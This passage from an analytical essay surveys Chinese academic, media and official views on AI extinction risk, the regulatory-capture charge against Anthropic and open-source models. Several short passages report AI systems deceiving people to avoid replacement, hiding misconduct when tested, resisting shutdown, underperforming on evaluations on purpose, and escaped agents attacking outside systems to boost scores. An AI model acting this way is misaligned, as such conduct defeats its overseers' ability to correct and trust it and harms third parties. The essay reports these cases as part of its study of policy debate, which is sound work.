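4. AI will put an end to wage labour and to the capitalists who live off it, and humanity will survive.

The second step does not follow from the first. Even if no machine can ever share or replace human essence, a machine, or a person using one, could still kill people. The danger was counterfactual in 2022 in the sense that nothing of the kind had happened, which is also true of every disaster before it happens.

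The third step is more convincing for present harms than for loss of control. A call centre owner may replace staff with software to save money, and under other rules the same software might shorten everyone's working week. But an AI agent could break out of its test environment as easily in a state laboratory as in a private one. Wang Shuixing could answer that competition for profit makes laboratories careless, which is probably true. Rivalry between states can make them careless too, though, so ending capitalism in one country would not remove the pressure. The argument may also apply to China's own AI companies, which hire workers and compete for profit.

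Wang Shuixing also argues in the essay that AI's benefits for human development deserve more attention than its negative effects. Gebru and Bender want the public to focus on exploited workers instead of extinction, while Wang wants it to focus on progress. All three play down extinction, but someone who followed Wang's advice might also pay less attention to present harms.

Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, adds a philosophical reason for calm in *自动社会机械大脑*. Liu describes AI as an automatic "social mechanical brain" whose intelligence is still the social intelligence of human beings. Liu considers it an idealist error to see AI as a non-human force, meaning that this view mistakes a social power for something outside society. This resembles Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection to treating AI as a separate species. But a human product can still escape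 human control, and Marx used the word "alienation" for people being dominated by their own creations.

Not all Marxist writers are so dismissive. In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, Wang Yaqi (2026) of Shandong Second Medical University describes machinery as a tool of exploitation in much the same way, but treats the question of how far AI threatens human existence as rational foresight and wants society to guard against the risks. The difference between the 2022 and 2026 articles might reflect four years of progress in AI, but two articles are too few to show a trend.

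### Discrimination, labour and the Global South

Gebru and many of her allies make discrimination by race and gender central to their case against the AI industry. It is much less prominent in the Chinese texts. Chen spends several pages on techno-feudalism and unemployment but mentions discrimination once, in a list of seven kinds of technical problem, as the danger that biased data will make hiring and credit scores unfair by race, gender or class.

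*A Taxonomic Analysis of the Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin Xi, 2024) is the clearest exception. Lin, of Fudan's Institute for Advanced Study in Social Sciences, sorts the risks of unrestrained AI development into three injustices. Injustice of representation arises when models divide people into categories through their inputs and outputs. Injustice of distribution arises when algorithms help decide who gets society's resources. Injustice of interaction arises when people deal with one another through AI. Lin also borrows the word "alignment" from people who fear losing control of superintelligence and uses it to mean making AI fit society's values. But Lin blames accelerationism, not fear of extinction, for injustice.

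Western work on hidden labour also reaches Chinese readers without the distraction argument, as Crawford's did in Fortune China. *Broadening Technological Imaginations* (2026) is a conversation in a Hong Kong communication journal between Kalindi Vora, an anthropologist at Yale, and Donna Chu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They discuss global outsourcing, the invisible labour that keeps automated systems running, and the narrow group of designers who decide what technology should be.

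The meaning of global inequality changes more. Western critics who write about underpaid data workers object to the AI industry's presence in poor countries, while several Chinese scholars object to poor countries being left out. In *从独占幻想到全球共享*, Gao Qiqi (2024), a political scientist in Shanghai, accuses the United States of wanting to keep "singularity productivity" (奇点生产力) for itself, by which Gao means the new productive power that comes from widespread use of AI. Gao expects that the American attempt will cause a general crisis of capitalism, possibly in the developed West first, and wants China to lead a new round of globalisation that offers developing countries a way forward.

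In Western debates the singularity is often the moment when humans may lose control, whereas here it is a source of wealth that somebody is hoarding. Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025), in *人类智能文明新形态*, share the concern with catching up, conceding that capitalist countries have a head start in AI but arguing that socialism gives it more room to develop. Labelling work and mining hardly fit this argument, because a country that needs more AI will also need more of both.

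DeepSeek, the Chinese company that gives away its models, fits the capture argument very well. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan, writes in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) that DeepSeek's free, open-source strategy has cast a shadow over America's technological monopoly and the profits that investors expected from it. Wang thus shares the capture argument's objection to monopoly. But the argument also claims that companies spread fear to protect that monopoly, and praising DeepSeek does not amount to making that claim.

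Some of the texts do discuss harms inside China. Chen reports that Chinese shopping platforms have widely introduced AI customer service since 2024 and dismissed many of the staff who handled complaints. Consumers, Chen adds, seldom realise that others may lose their jobs for this convenience. Old people struggle with digital services, and foreigners without a Chinese phone number or bank card cannot use Chinese apps. Chen also warns against introducing large-scale digital governance where privacy protection is weak, without naming a country, though the examples that follow are Chinese.

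Wang Chen and Ren Xiangshi (2026), writing in the same journal as Chen, discuss mental health in *构建以“心”为原点的人机关系*. They cite a conservative estimate of 95 million people with depressive disorders in China and a survey in which 10.6% of adults showed a risk of depression. They think digital technology spreads and amplifies human weaknesses. The figures show that China has a serious problem, but they cover illness from every cause and don't measure how much of it comes from AI.

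These papers attribute harms in China to companies, careless administrators or technology in general. They don't discuss surveillance by the Chinese state, although surveillance is one of the Western critics' main subjects. Political caution is an obvious explanation, but an article on techno-feudalism would have little reason to discuss state surveillance anyway.

### Scholars who take extinction seriously

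In Weng Chunlu's account (*从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 2025), the study of everyday risks takes attention away from catastrophe, which reverses the distraction argument. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, complains that research on AI safety still relies on methods for managing ordinary social risks and neglects the future effects of a disaster. The article uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as its model. Weng wants designers to plan for the worst case, set safety thresholds, build in spare capacity for failures, and stop harms such as energy consumption and "ethical debt" from passing to later generations.

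Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, published *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) in 中国社会科学, one of China's most prestigious journals. Yang argues against the idea that AI will progress smoothly from narrow systems to general intelligence and then to superintelligence, and sees breaks at which AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. If Yang is right, experience with today's hiring software would be a poor guide to superintelligence. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), also by Yang, reviews proposals for managing the danger, including superalignment and the "scientist AI" associated with Yoshua Bengio. The Western figures named there are safety researchers, not fairness critics.

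Others accept the danger as a premise and address a different question. Xia Yonghong (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that programmers cannot write human values into a machine because values depend on common sense, which no list of rules captures. A machine with a body that learned from its surroundings might develop values of its own, but these could turn out to be hostile and threaten human existence. Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis" in place of simple obedience. Xia treats extinction risk as a reason to change the design, and this reasoning does not depend on whether companies profit from fear.

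Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, makes the case to a general audience in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a newspaper dialogue. The interviewer suggests that people have always learned to manage new technologies, which is close to Xiao Feng's comparison with the fear of machines. Zeng replies that no earlier tool could think independently and surpass its makers. In experiments, current language models have deceived people when they faced replacement and hidden misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. Zeng argues that a superintelligence would be much more worrying, because its great ability could turn a small error in its goals into a catastrophe.

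The evidence about current models is relevant, and the attacks by escaped agents in the summer of 2026 have made it stronger. The step from there to superintelligence needs more support, because Zeng assumes without argument that deception will grow with ability and that methods of control will not keep up. Zeng also says that a superintelligence would be conscious and close to a living being. The argument would be better without this claim, since a system can pursue a harmful goal whether or not it feels anything, as Zhang Jiaxin's *AI末日论* explained to readers of Science and Technology Daily. Chen similarly makes too much of apparent signs of inner life, quoting AI agents on a chat platform that complained about their "masters", though models trained on human writing would produce such complaints even without an inner life.

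In the reply, Zeng also ranks present harms below a future one, which is what the Western critics object to. Zeng says that the risks of superintelligence go far beyond "partial fields" (局部领域) such as employment, privacy and education, but does not suggest that governments should ignore present harms.

Two texts from Fudan connect present harms with existential risk instead of ranking them. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao put both on one scale. They argue that most existential risk begins with AI that pursues the wrong goal, which has already caused trouble with algorithms and employment and could end in human extinction, for instance through changes in warfare and the climate. They doubt that superintelligence is close, and they want to narrow the gap in AI governance between developed and developing countries. A Fudan report for the 2026 World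 Artificial Intelligence Conference, *放心与放大*, argues that opaque systems, unequal algorithmic power and the weakening of human agency will not go away as AI improves, and that general AI would magnify them.

This is the best answer in the sample to the distraction argument, although it is not a reply to Gebru or Bender. If present harms and future dangers have the same causes, work on one should help with the other. An auditor who can explain why a program rejected a job applicant may learn something about how to inspect a more powerful system. The approach works less well for harms that have little to do with wrong goals or opaque systems, such as low pay for data workers. Companies underpay these workers knowingly, and a perfectly controllable AI would not raise their wages.

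## Chinese commentary on open source and American power

Four of fifteen Chinese opinion pieces published since the start of 2025 contain the capture argument. None clearly contains the distraction argument, so none clearly combines the two as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2023.

The Chinese writers here also cite different Western figures against Anthropic and OpenAI, naming Yann LeCun, David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley instead of Gebru, Bender or Torres. Several go further than these Americans and claim that fear of AI serves the United States.

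### Xiong and Amadeu on DeepSeek

Both arguments are likely to appear in an attack on big technology companies that also praises open models. In *DeepSeek为什么要开源?*, Xiong Jie (熊节) and Sérgio Amadeu ask why DeepSeek gives its models away. Guancha (观察者网), a nationalist news and opinion site where Xiong is a columnist, published the Chinese text. Amadeu is a Brazilian sociologist and long-standing advocate of free software. DeepSeek's model translated the article, Guancha's editors revised it, and a Portuguese version was due to appear in a Brazilian book on AI and class.

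Xiong and Amadeu assume that technology is never neutral, so the leader in AI can influence whether it concentrates or spreads power. The United States leads because a few large companies control the computing power, and Washington protects that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek worked around the restrictions by making its models more efficient, which also made them cheap. According to Xiong and Amadeu, a million tokens (pieces of words) cost 16 yuan from DeepSeek in January 2025 and up to 438 yuan from ChatGPT, about 27 times as much. Poorer countries can therefore build "sovereign AI" on DeepSeek's models without giving their data to an American company, and Xiong and Amadeu report that Indonesia and India have begun to do so.

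They doubt that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba share DeepSeek's commitment to openness, and they point out twice that open source does not supply the infrastructure for AI. Widder and colleagues make much the same objection to the American defence of open models.

Xiong and Amadeu come closest to addressing the extinction debate in a paragraph about Elon Musk. They say American technology elites believe that AGI is near, that it will replace people in all intellectual work, and that nobody will be able to challenge American dominance if the United States gets it first. They answer that neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek, nor any known research, shows any sign of approaching AGI, a claim that was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now.

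Unlike Bender, who doubts AGI in order to dismiss a warning, Xiong and Amadeu doubt it in order to rebut the boast that America could win the race for good. They never mention human extinction, loss of control over AI, the pause letter or the 2023 extinction statement in either the Chinese text or the English version printed below it.

The word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, occurs five times in the Chinese text but never refers to preventing accidents with AI, so a keyword search could easily mislead a researcher. Two uses refer to national security, one to security against international threats, one to cybersecurity, and one to the more secure responses of a model that runs on the user's own device.

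The article therefore contains neither argument, although a reader could easily remember it as containing both. Xiong and Amadeu distrust large companies, doubt AGI, favour open models and worry about work and the environment. But both arguments depend on a fear of AI that the article does not discuss. Xiong and Amadeu present American chip policy as the obstacle to DeepSeek, and explain that policy as an attempt to stay ahead of China. They do not accuse anyone of using safety as a pretext.

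The text mentions present harms briefly at the end, where it advises governments to reduce the environmental damage and insecure work that automated systems have caused "in capitalist countries". In a Brazilian book, this is a remark about the readers' own country, but on a Chinese site it sounds like a description of other people's problems, because China officially calls itself socialist. The same harms can occur in China, where data centres also use electricity and employers can also replace staff with software.

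### Powell and Cai Cuihong

Chinese editors commission work from foreigners such as Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. In *Chinese AI path opens world of opportunity*, an article for China Daily, Powell (2025) reverses the capture argument by accusing the United States of wanting too little regulation. Powell argues that Washington treats concern about AI "safety" as an obstacle and prefers few rules to free American companies from other countries' laws.

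Powell quotes the researcher Roberto González, who found that years of "AI hype" from technology leaders, investors and journalists helped interest American military leaders in Silicon Valley's products. The Western critics also complain of hype, but the hype González describes is the promise of better weapons, not talk of extinction.

A Chinese version from 中国观察智库, China Daily's China Watch think tank, has an extra sentence that compares American technology companies to rentiers and credits Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand with the idea of techno-feudalism. Chen Yun relied on the same two writers. The English edition may have cut the sentence for length.

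Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, mentions points used in both arguments but makes neither argument. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview available in English from a Fudan research centre, Cai says American startups and their investors fear that only large companies will be able to afford safety evaluations, registration and legal liability. Democrats, Cai says, worry about displaced workers, discriminatory algorithms, copyright, privacy and excessive market power. Cai reports these as American positions and connects neither with fear of extinction. Cai also describes Anthropic as giving more weight to safety, without suggesting a hidden motive.

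Cai's proposals suggest that Cai does not accept the distraction argument. Cai wants China and the United States to keep human control over nuclear weapons, warn each other of serious AI accidents, and develop common tests, including tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives. Someone who thought loss of control was a marketing story would be unlikely to put it on a diplomatic agenda. Cai also suggests that Chinese developers going abroad adopt different degrees of openness for different technologies, rather than give everything away.

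### Doomsday talk as a business

Anthropic's warnings in 2026 drew more direct accusations. On 4 June the company's research institute warned that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years, and called for a coordinated slowdown or pause. Yao Xu, Zhang Ao and three colleagues at Fudan replied in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

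Much of their case is about timing. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and the call for a pause came three days later. They add that the evidence of danger was also good advertising. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its internal repositories in May, which could please investors as well as alarm regulators.

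The Chinese commentaries take the regulatory capture argument from Americans. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source models, and the analyst Holger Mueller asks whether the company wants to freeze competition in its favour. The commentaries cite LeCun only as a technical sceptic, for his view that physical constraints will limit AI's ability to improve itself.

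The dates are suggestive, but Yao and colleagues also say that Anthropic had been publishing warnings regularly since 2025, so a share sale at any point after that would have followed a recent warning. Their suspicion doesn't mean they dismiss the danger, because Yao and Zhang had argued in 2024 that AI with the wrong goals could lead to human extinction.

Yao makes the capture argument directly in a second article, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), written with Guo Borui. It discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Yao and Guo argue that the law would cost Anthropic little because it has already built expensive tests into its development process, while startups, universities and open-source developers would have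 to start paying for them. Anthropic's past spending would then give it an advantage over its competitors.

The threshold weakens this reasoning, because few university groups or small startups train models large enough to cross it, and the rest would be exempt. The argument is stronger for a large open-weight developer like DeepSeek.

In September a wider Chinese audience met a different version of the charge. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the technology site ifanr said had been viewed more than 170 million times. In 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), ifanr asked whether there was a business behind the idea of AI destroying the world. Most of the article retells a long post by the American blogger Kevin Bass, which LeCun had shared. Bass's argument runs as follows:

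1. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, bought shares in Anthropic early on and reportedly put them into a nonprofit vehicle.
2. Charitable money linked to Moskovitz pays for much of the research and some of the journalism on AI risk.
3. When Anthropic's value rises, the people who warn about AI therefore have more to spend.
4. Their warnings increase the demand for independent testing, and Amodei has recommended METR, a testing organisation that Bass places in the same network.

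The shares were worth about $500 million in early 2025. At Anthropic's 2026 valuation they could be worth up to $7.7 billion, so the potential conflict of interest is not trivial. But 爱范儿 reports that readers found no direct grant to METR from Moskovitz's foundations, and objected that a grant would not make METR's work fraudulent. Bass's argument does not involve open-source competitors or present harms. It resembles the Western critics' claim that fear brings money and influence, but not their claim that fear hides anything.

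ifanr's writers add that AI doomsday theory can hardly lose. If models improve, the danger is approaching, and if no disaster happens, the warnings must have worked. That is a fair complaint about vague warnings. A prediction such as Anthropic's, that AI may design its successors within two years, gives critics something to check.

*AGI的胆小者游戏* ("AGI's Game of Chicken", 2026), a column first published on WeChat and carried by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives almost the opposite explanation. The pseudonymous columnist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are running short of good news: both have postponed going public, the price of a token has fallen by more than half from its peak, and programming is the only large source of income. The columnist guesses that the companies want an arms-control treaty so that they can blame governments for slower growth, and advises Chinese developers to keep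 going at full speed.

Commentary in June explained the warning as a way to help Anthropic sell shares, and commentary in September explained it as an excuse for the delay in selling them. Either explanation could have been true at the time. But an appeal to self-interest that fits both situations equally well is little help in understanding why the company gives warnings.

The bluntest version of the capture argument comes from an anonymous commenter quoted in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026). The article quotes hostile replies from American social media to Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The commenter accuses Anthropic of wanting something like a federal bank charter and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before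 its money runs out. Neither, the commenter writes, wants to compete with Google, open source or China before becoming a protected monopoly.

This repeats the capture argument without attribution, and the facts only partly fit it. A six-week delay sets Anthropic back somewhat if its competitors keep training. But fourteen days sets it back much less, and Amodei wants regulators to make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

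These writers allege regulatory capture in plainer language than the Chinese term for it, 监管俘获. It is still unclear whether any Chinese writers use Cal Newport's phrase "doom trolling".

### From company interest to national interest

*美国为什么想封禁中国开源AI* ("Why the United States wants to ban Chinese open-source AI", 2026), from Guancha's research column 心智观察所, moves from an argument about companies to one about countries. It first argues that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on models and need to keep them scarce to make a profit, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot give away models that are nearly as good. In its account, the closed companies therefore have a reason to call open models dangerous. The article cites Gurley, who said that lobbyists were presenting ordinary competition as a security threat.

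Guancha then asks why, if AI is really so dangerous, people argue about restricting competitors rather than every country. It concludes that American safety advocates assume the most advanced AI should be controlled by Americans. The victims in the American version of the capture argument are usually American startups, but in Guancha's version a rule against open models looks aimed at China, because the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese.

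Guancha traces this attitude to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rationalist community around LessWrong. Torres's TESCREAL label also includes rationalism, but nothing suggests that Guancha took the idea from Torres. Torres objects that the movement neglects living people for the sake of future ones, whereas Guancha objects that it considers Chinese engineers incapable of original work. Guancha also accuses rationalists of demanding a pause for open models while staying silent about closed ones. This is wrong about Yudkowsky, who wants the American companies to stop as well. Guancha concedes that safety is a real problem but says it can also protect existing interests.

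Both Fudan articles move from commerce to national security. Yao and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos, reportedly with help from the company's engineers. They also argue that Anthropic's two limits on military use, no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect the American public. The first limit does, but the second, as they describe it, has no geographical boundary. Yao and Guo have better evidence for this claim, since Amodei's June essay proposed banning only the *domestic* use of such weapons.

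By September some writers barely mentioned the companies' profits. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" that aimed to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI* (2026), blames America's "technology right". It opens by likening the proposal to 反内卷, a Chinese slogan against ruinous competition between companies, and says the proposal exposed what some people in American technology really want.

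This charge rests on Amodei's proposals as well as guesses about motives. Guancha's (观察者网) *AI"踩不踩刹车",怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) describes his proposal that democracies slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China, and that they tighten controls on chips, on copying models through their outputs, and on model weights. A Chinese reader can object to this without deciding whether Amodei is sincere about safety. The same article mentions warnings from Reuters Breakingviews and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that the risks of American AI are real.

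The claim that doomsday talk serves the American government is harder to defend. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as fear of technological change, and IT之家's *你只是怕了* (2026) reported his remarks to Chinese readers. The Pentagon had also classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A defender of the Global Times could answer that American companies and officials disagree about how fast to develop AI but agree on staying ahead of China. That is probably right, but then their shared aim is American leadership, which many Americans pursue by denying that AI is dangerous.

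Sacks is an awkward source for the same reason. The Fudan researchers cite his accusation against Anthropic, but Hu Xijin's *美方极力想窒息中国* (2026) describes him as a China hawk who says the United States has three to six months to act before it loses its advantage.

Hu, a former editor of the Global Times, believes the warning and uses it to criticize the United States, where it originated. Hu adds that about 700 of the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. Hu explains the attack by comparing American AI to a huge brain without a body, which gets bored and makes trouble because it lacks electricity, factories and useful work. Chinese AI, Hu claims, grows up healthy because banks, hospitals and power grids give it something to do.

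The image doesn't explain why a Chinese model would be safer. Electricity and customers affect how much people use a model, but not which goals it acquires in training or what it will do with access to a network. Hu accepts the part of the extinction argument that most Western critics reject, but treats it as a problem specific to America.

The shift from company interest to national interest happens within particular articles more than over time. Powell was already writing about American dominance in February 2025, while InfoQ's commenter returned to company profits in December 2026. The accusation against the United States also continued after Americans' demands changed. Powell attacked a government that wanted few rules, and the Global Times attacked executives who wanted more restraint.

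### Whether present harms still matter

These texts mostly use present harms to criticize the United States. In *要对美国"人工智能霸凌"说"不"* (2026), an interview with Guancha, the commentator Gao Zhikai accuses Washington of "AI bullying" through closed models and military contracts. Guancha illustrates the interview with the American bombing of an Iranian school on 28 February, which it says killed 168 people and which some suspect was connected with an AI error. If AI did contribute, the bombing is among the most serious present harms. Concern for the victims would lead to limits on every army's use of AI, including China's, but the interview uses the bombing to support a case against American leadership.

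Cai treats the subject more calmly but divides it in a similar way. The interview covers American anxiety about jobs, privacy and false content, and local protests over the water and electricity that data centres use. It describes China's difficulties as shortages of advanced chips, common data standards, specialists and foreign trust. It mentions data labelling, which the Western critics describe as exploited labour, only as expert work that China is short of.

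Dong Jielin is the clearest exception. Dong's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), written for the Economic Observer and reposted by Huxiu, proposes scoring the AI race separately for companies, countries and individuals, because one can win while another loses. Dong asks of both China and the United States whether a stronger state also gives ordinary people more opportunity, choice and dignity.

Dong uses the same method to make a more careful form of the capture argument. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. Dong explains each company's position by what it sells. Nvidia and the cloud providers earn more when people run more models, Meta wants models to be cheap so that its other products benefit, and companies that charge for closed models stress the danger of releasing them. Dong adds that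 these commercial interests do not make the safety concerns false.

Zhou Zhou comes closest to the distraction argument. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay for the newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) argues that the quarrel between doomsayers and optimists hides a struggle over who gets to write the rules, in which the public has no part. Western critics also think the doomsday debate obscures a question of power. But Zhou blames the hardware companies that deny the risks as much as the laboratories that announce them, and is concerned with control over AI in general, not low pay or discrimination.

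### The cases side by side

In the table, "in part" means that a writer uses only some of the argument's claims. Powell and Amadeu are the two foreign authors.

| Piece | Distraction argument | Capture argument | Who gains from fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Amadeu | No | No | Not discussed |
| Powell | No | Reversed | Not discussed |
| Cai | No | Compliance costs only | Not discussed |
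| Yao and colleagues | No | Yes, citing Americans | Anthropic, then the US |
| Yao and Guo | No | Yes | Anthropic, then the US |
| 爱范儿 | No | In part | Anthropic and risk researchers |
| 虎嗅网 | No | In part | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| InfoQ | No | Yes, citing a commenter | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Guancha, July | No | Yes | Closed companies, then the US |
| Global Times | No | No | The US |
| Guancha, September | No | No | The US |
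| Hu | No | No | The US |
| Gao | No | No | Not discussed |
| Dong | No | In part | Closed companies |
| Zhou | In part | In part | All sides |

A "no" is most reliable for Xiong and Amadeu, Powell, Cai and the two Fudan articles, because it is based on the full text. All the pieces came from ordinary web searches, so the proportions may not hold for Chinese commentary in general.

### Replies to the Chinese commentators

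Accusing Anthropic of stirring up fear for profit does not answer people who fear AI and also oppose Anthropic. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and directed the warning at both, as IT之家 and 爱范儿 (ifanr) told Chinese readers. A plan to raise the share price, win a federal charter or excuse a delayed listing would explain a warning from Amodei much better than a resignation that accuses Amodei's company. Bass might answer that Anthropic's success funds the community that people like Coxon belong to. But then a warning would count as evidence of the scheme whether it helped or damaged the company, which is the same fault that ifanr finds in doomsday theory.

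Supporters of open models also have interests. Chinese open models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Dong, but for less than 4% of what users spend on Vercel, an American platform for developers. Giving models away has so far brought Chinese companies more influence than income. Influence is still valuable, so commentators who look for a motive behind every warning from Anthropic should also look for one behind free models.

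Openness also does not remove present harms. Dong acknowledges that nobody can recall an open model after its release, although closed systems can also fail in ways outsiders cannot inspect. A fraudster can download an open model and use it to imitate voices without any company's permission, and the victim may well be Chinese.

The low prices that Xiong and Amadeu celebrate make one of their own worries, that AI will replace workers, more pressing. An employer who replaces staff with software saves more if the software costs a twenty-seventh as much. The model's openness does not help the dismissed workers, some of whom will be in China.

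## Official documents, scientists' statements and opinion surveys

Unlike columnists who attack American warnings about AI, officials have to decide what China should do. Chinese regulators were already writing rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms before the pause letter appeared in March 2023, so their concern with present harms can be explained without the influence of Western critics. Their aims also differ from those of the critics, since party leaders want above all to protect political stability.

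### Anquan in policy

Official statements are hard to interpret because *anquan* can mean safety or security. For years senior leaders promised AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judges from the context that they meant national security and Chinese control over the technology more than the behaviour of the systems. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. In a July 2026 discussion among specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

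The position of the word in a document sometimes helps show which dangers are meant. At the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. In their decision, the call follows clauses on food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. But the party's commentators then left this unclear. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, and an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

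This ambiguity affects the distraction argument. Western critics can contrast "AI safety", meaning work on extinction, with "AI ethics", meaning work on present harms. A Chinese official who asks for more AI *anquan* may want action on fraud, leaked data, forbidden political content and AI that escapes human control, so a Chinese writer needs more specific words to claim that one of these distracts from another. If translators always translate *anquan* as "safety", readers will find fear of extinction in documents about censorship, and if they always use "security", readers will miss real concern about losing control of AI.

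### Rules on content and children

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party's main internet regulator, issued the country's first two sets of AI rules in the year or so after September 2021. The rules required companies to evaluate their algorithms for *anquan* (safety or security). According to Sheehan, the aim was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Infringements of those rights would include fraud using a faked face or voice.

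Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined a later standard, which the CAC released in March 2025. It requires chatbot developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 main risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions in which Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art can count as extremism.

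Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's recommended some, along with official projects. This is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect from the standard.

Other rules protect people the Western critics would also want to protect. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a complete ban on virtual partners and family members for minors. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to test models for leaked data and hallucinations (made-up answers).

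Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in a CAC journal in September 2026. The first is to political security, where he fears that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours in a country with more than 500 million users of AI products. The next five are cyberattacks, leaked secrets, foreign technological monopoly, damage to social governance, and changes in warfare. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, without alleging that anyone had used them against China.

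In the social governance part of his article, Chen Yixin warns that opaque algorithms and poisoned data could amplify existing prejudice, according to 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Timnit Gebru objects to biased systems because they wrong the people they judge, whereas Chen treats bias as a problem for public order and government. None of his six headings concerns loss of control over AI. An official with these priorities would worry about present harms regardless of what people in Silicon Valley said about extinction, and would have little reason to draw on critics who also condemn state surveillance.

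His fourth risk, technological monopoly, resembles the capture argument. He accuses certain countries of invoking national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed ecosystems. The capture argument, however, blames companies that spread fear of AI.

### Loss of control in official frameworks

TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, has published a non-binding AI safety framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a plan for standards within four months of publishing the first framework.

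| Version | Loss of control | Examples of nearer harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first, so people need circuit breakers | Falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on AI |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models already resist shutdown, and AI has begun to speed up its own improvement | Discrimination, leaked personal data, injuries from robots |

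The descriptions of the first two versions come from Sheehan and Singer and from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), relies less on speculation and cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in evaluations, and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company there.

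TC260 puts this behaviour in the same group of "inherent" risks as algorithmic discrimination. One of its principles calls for timely action on dangers to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival together. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory similarly said, according to China Daily, that the second version should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Grouping the risks this way suggests that TC260 does not think concern for survival crowds out concern for discrimination.

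TC260's view of present harms still differs from the Western critics'. It treats data labelling as a source of error, which it attributes to incomplete rules, mistakes and labellers who lack ability, whereas the critics are concerned that labellers are underpaid. TC260 also finds fault with both closed and open models. Closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, while users can remove the safeguards from open models, and nobody can then repair every copy. TC260 is more even-handed here than the Chinese commentators who treat warnings about open models as an American trick.

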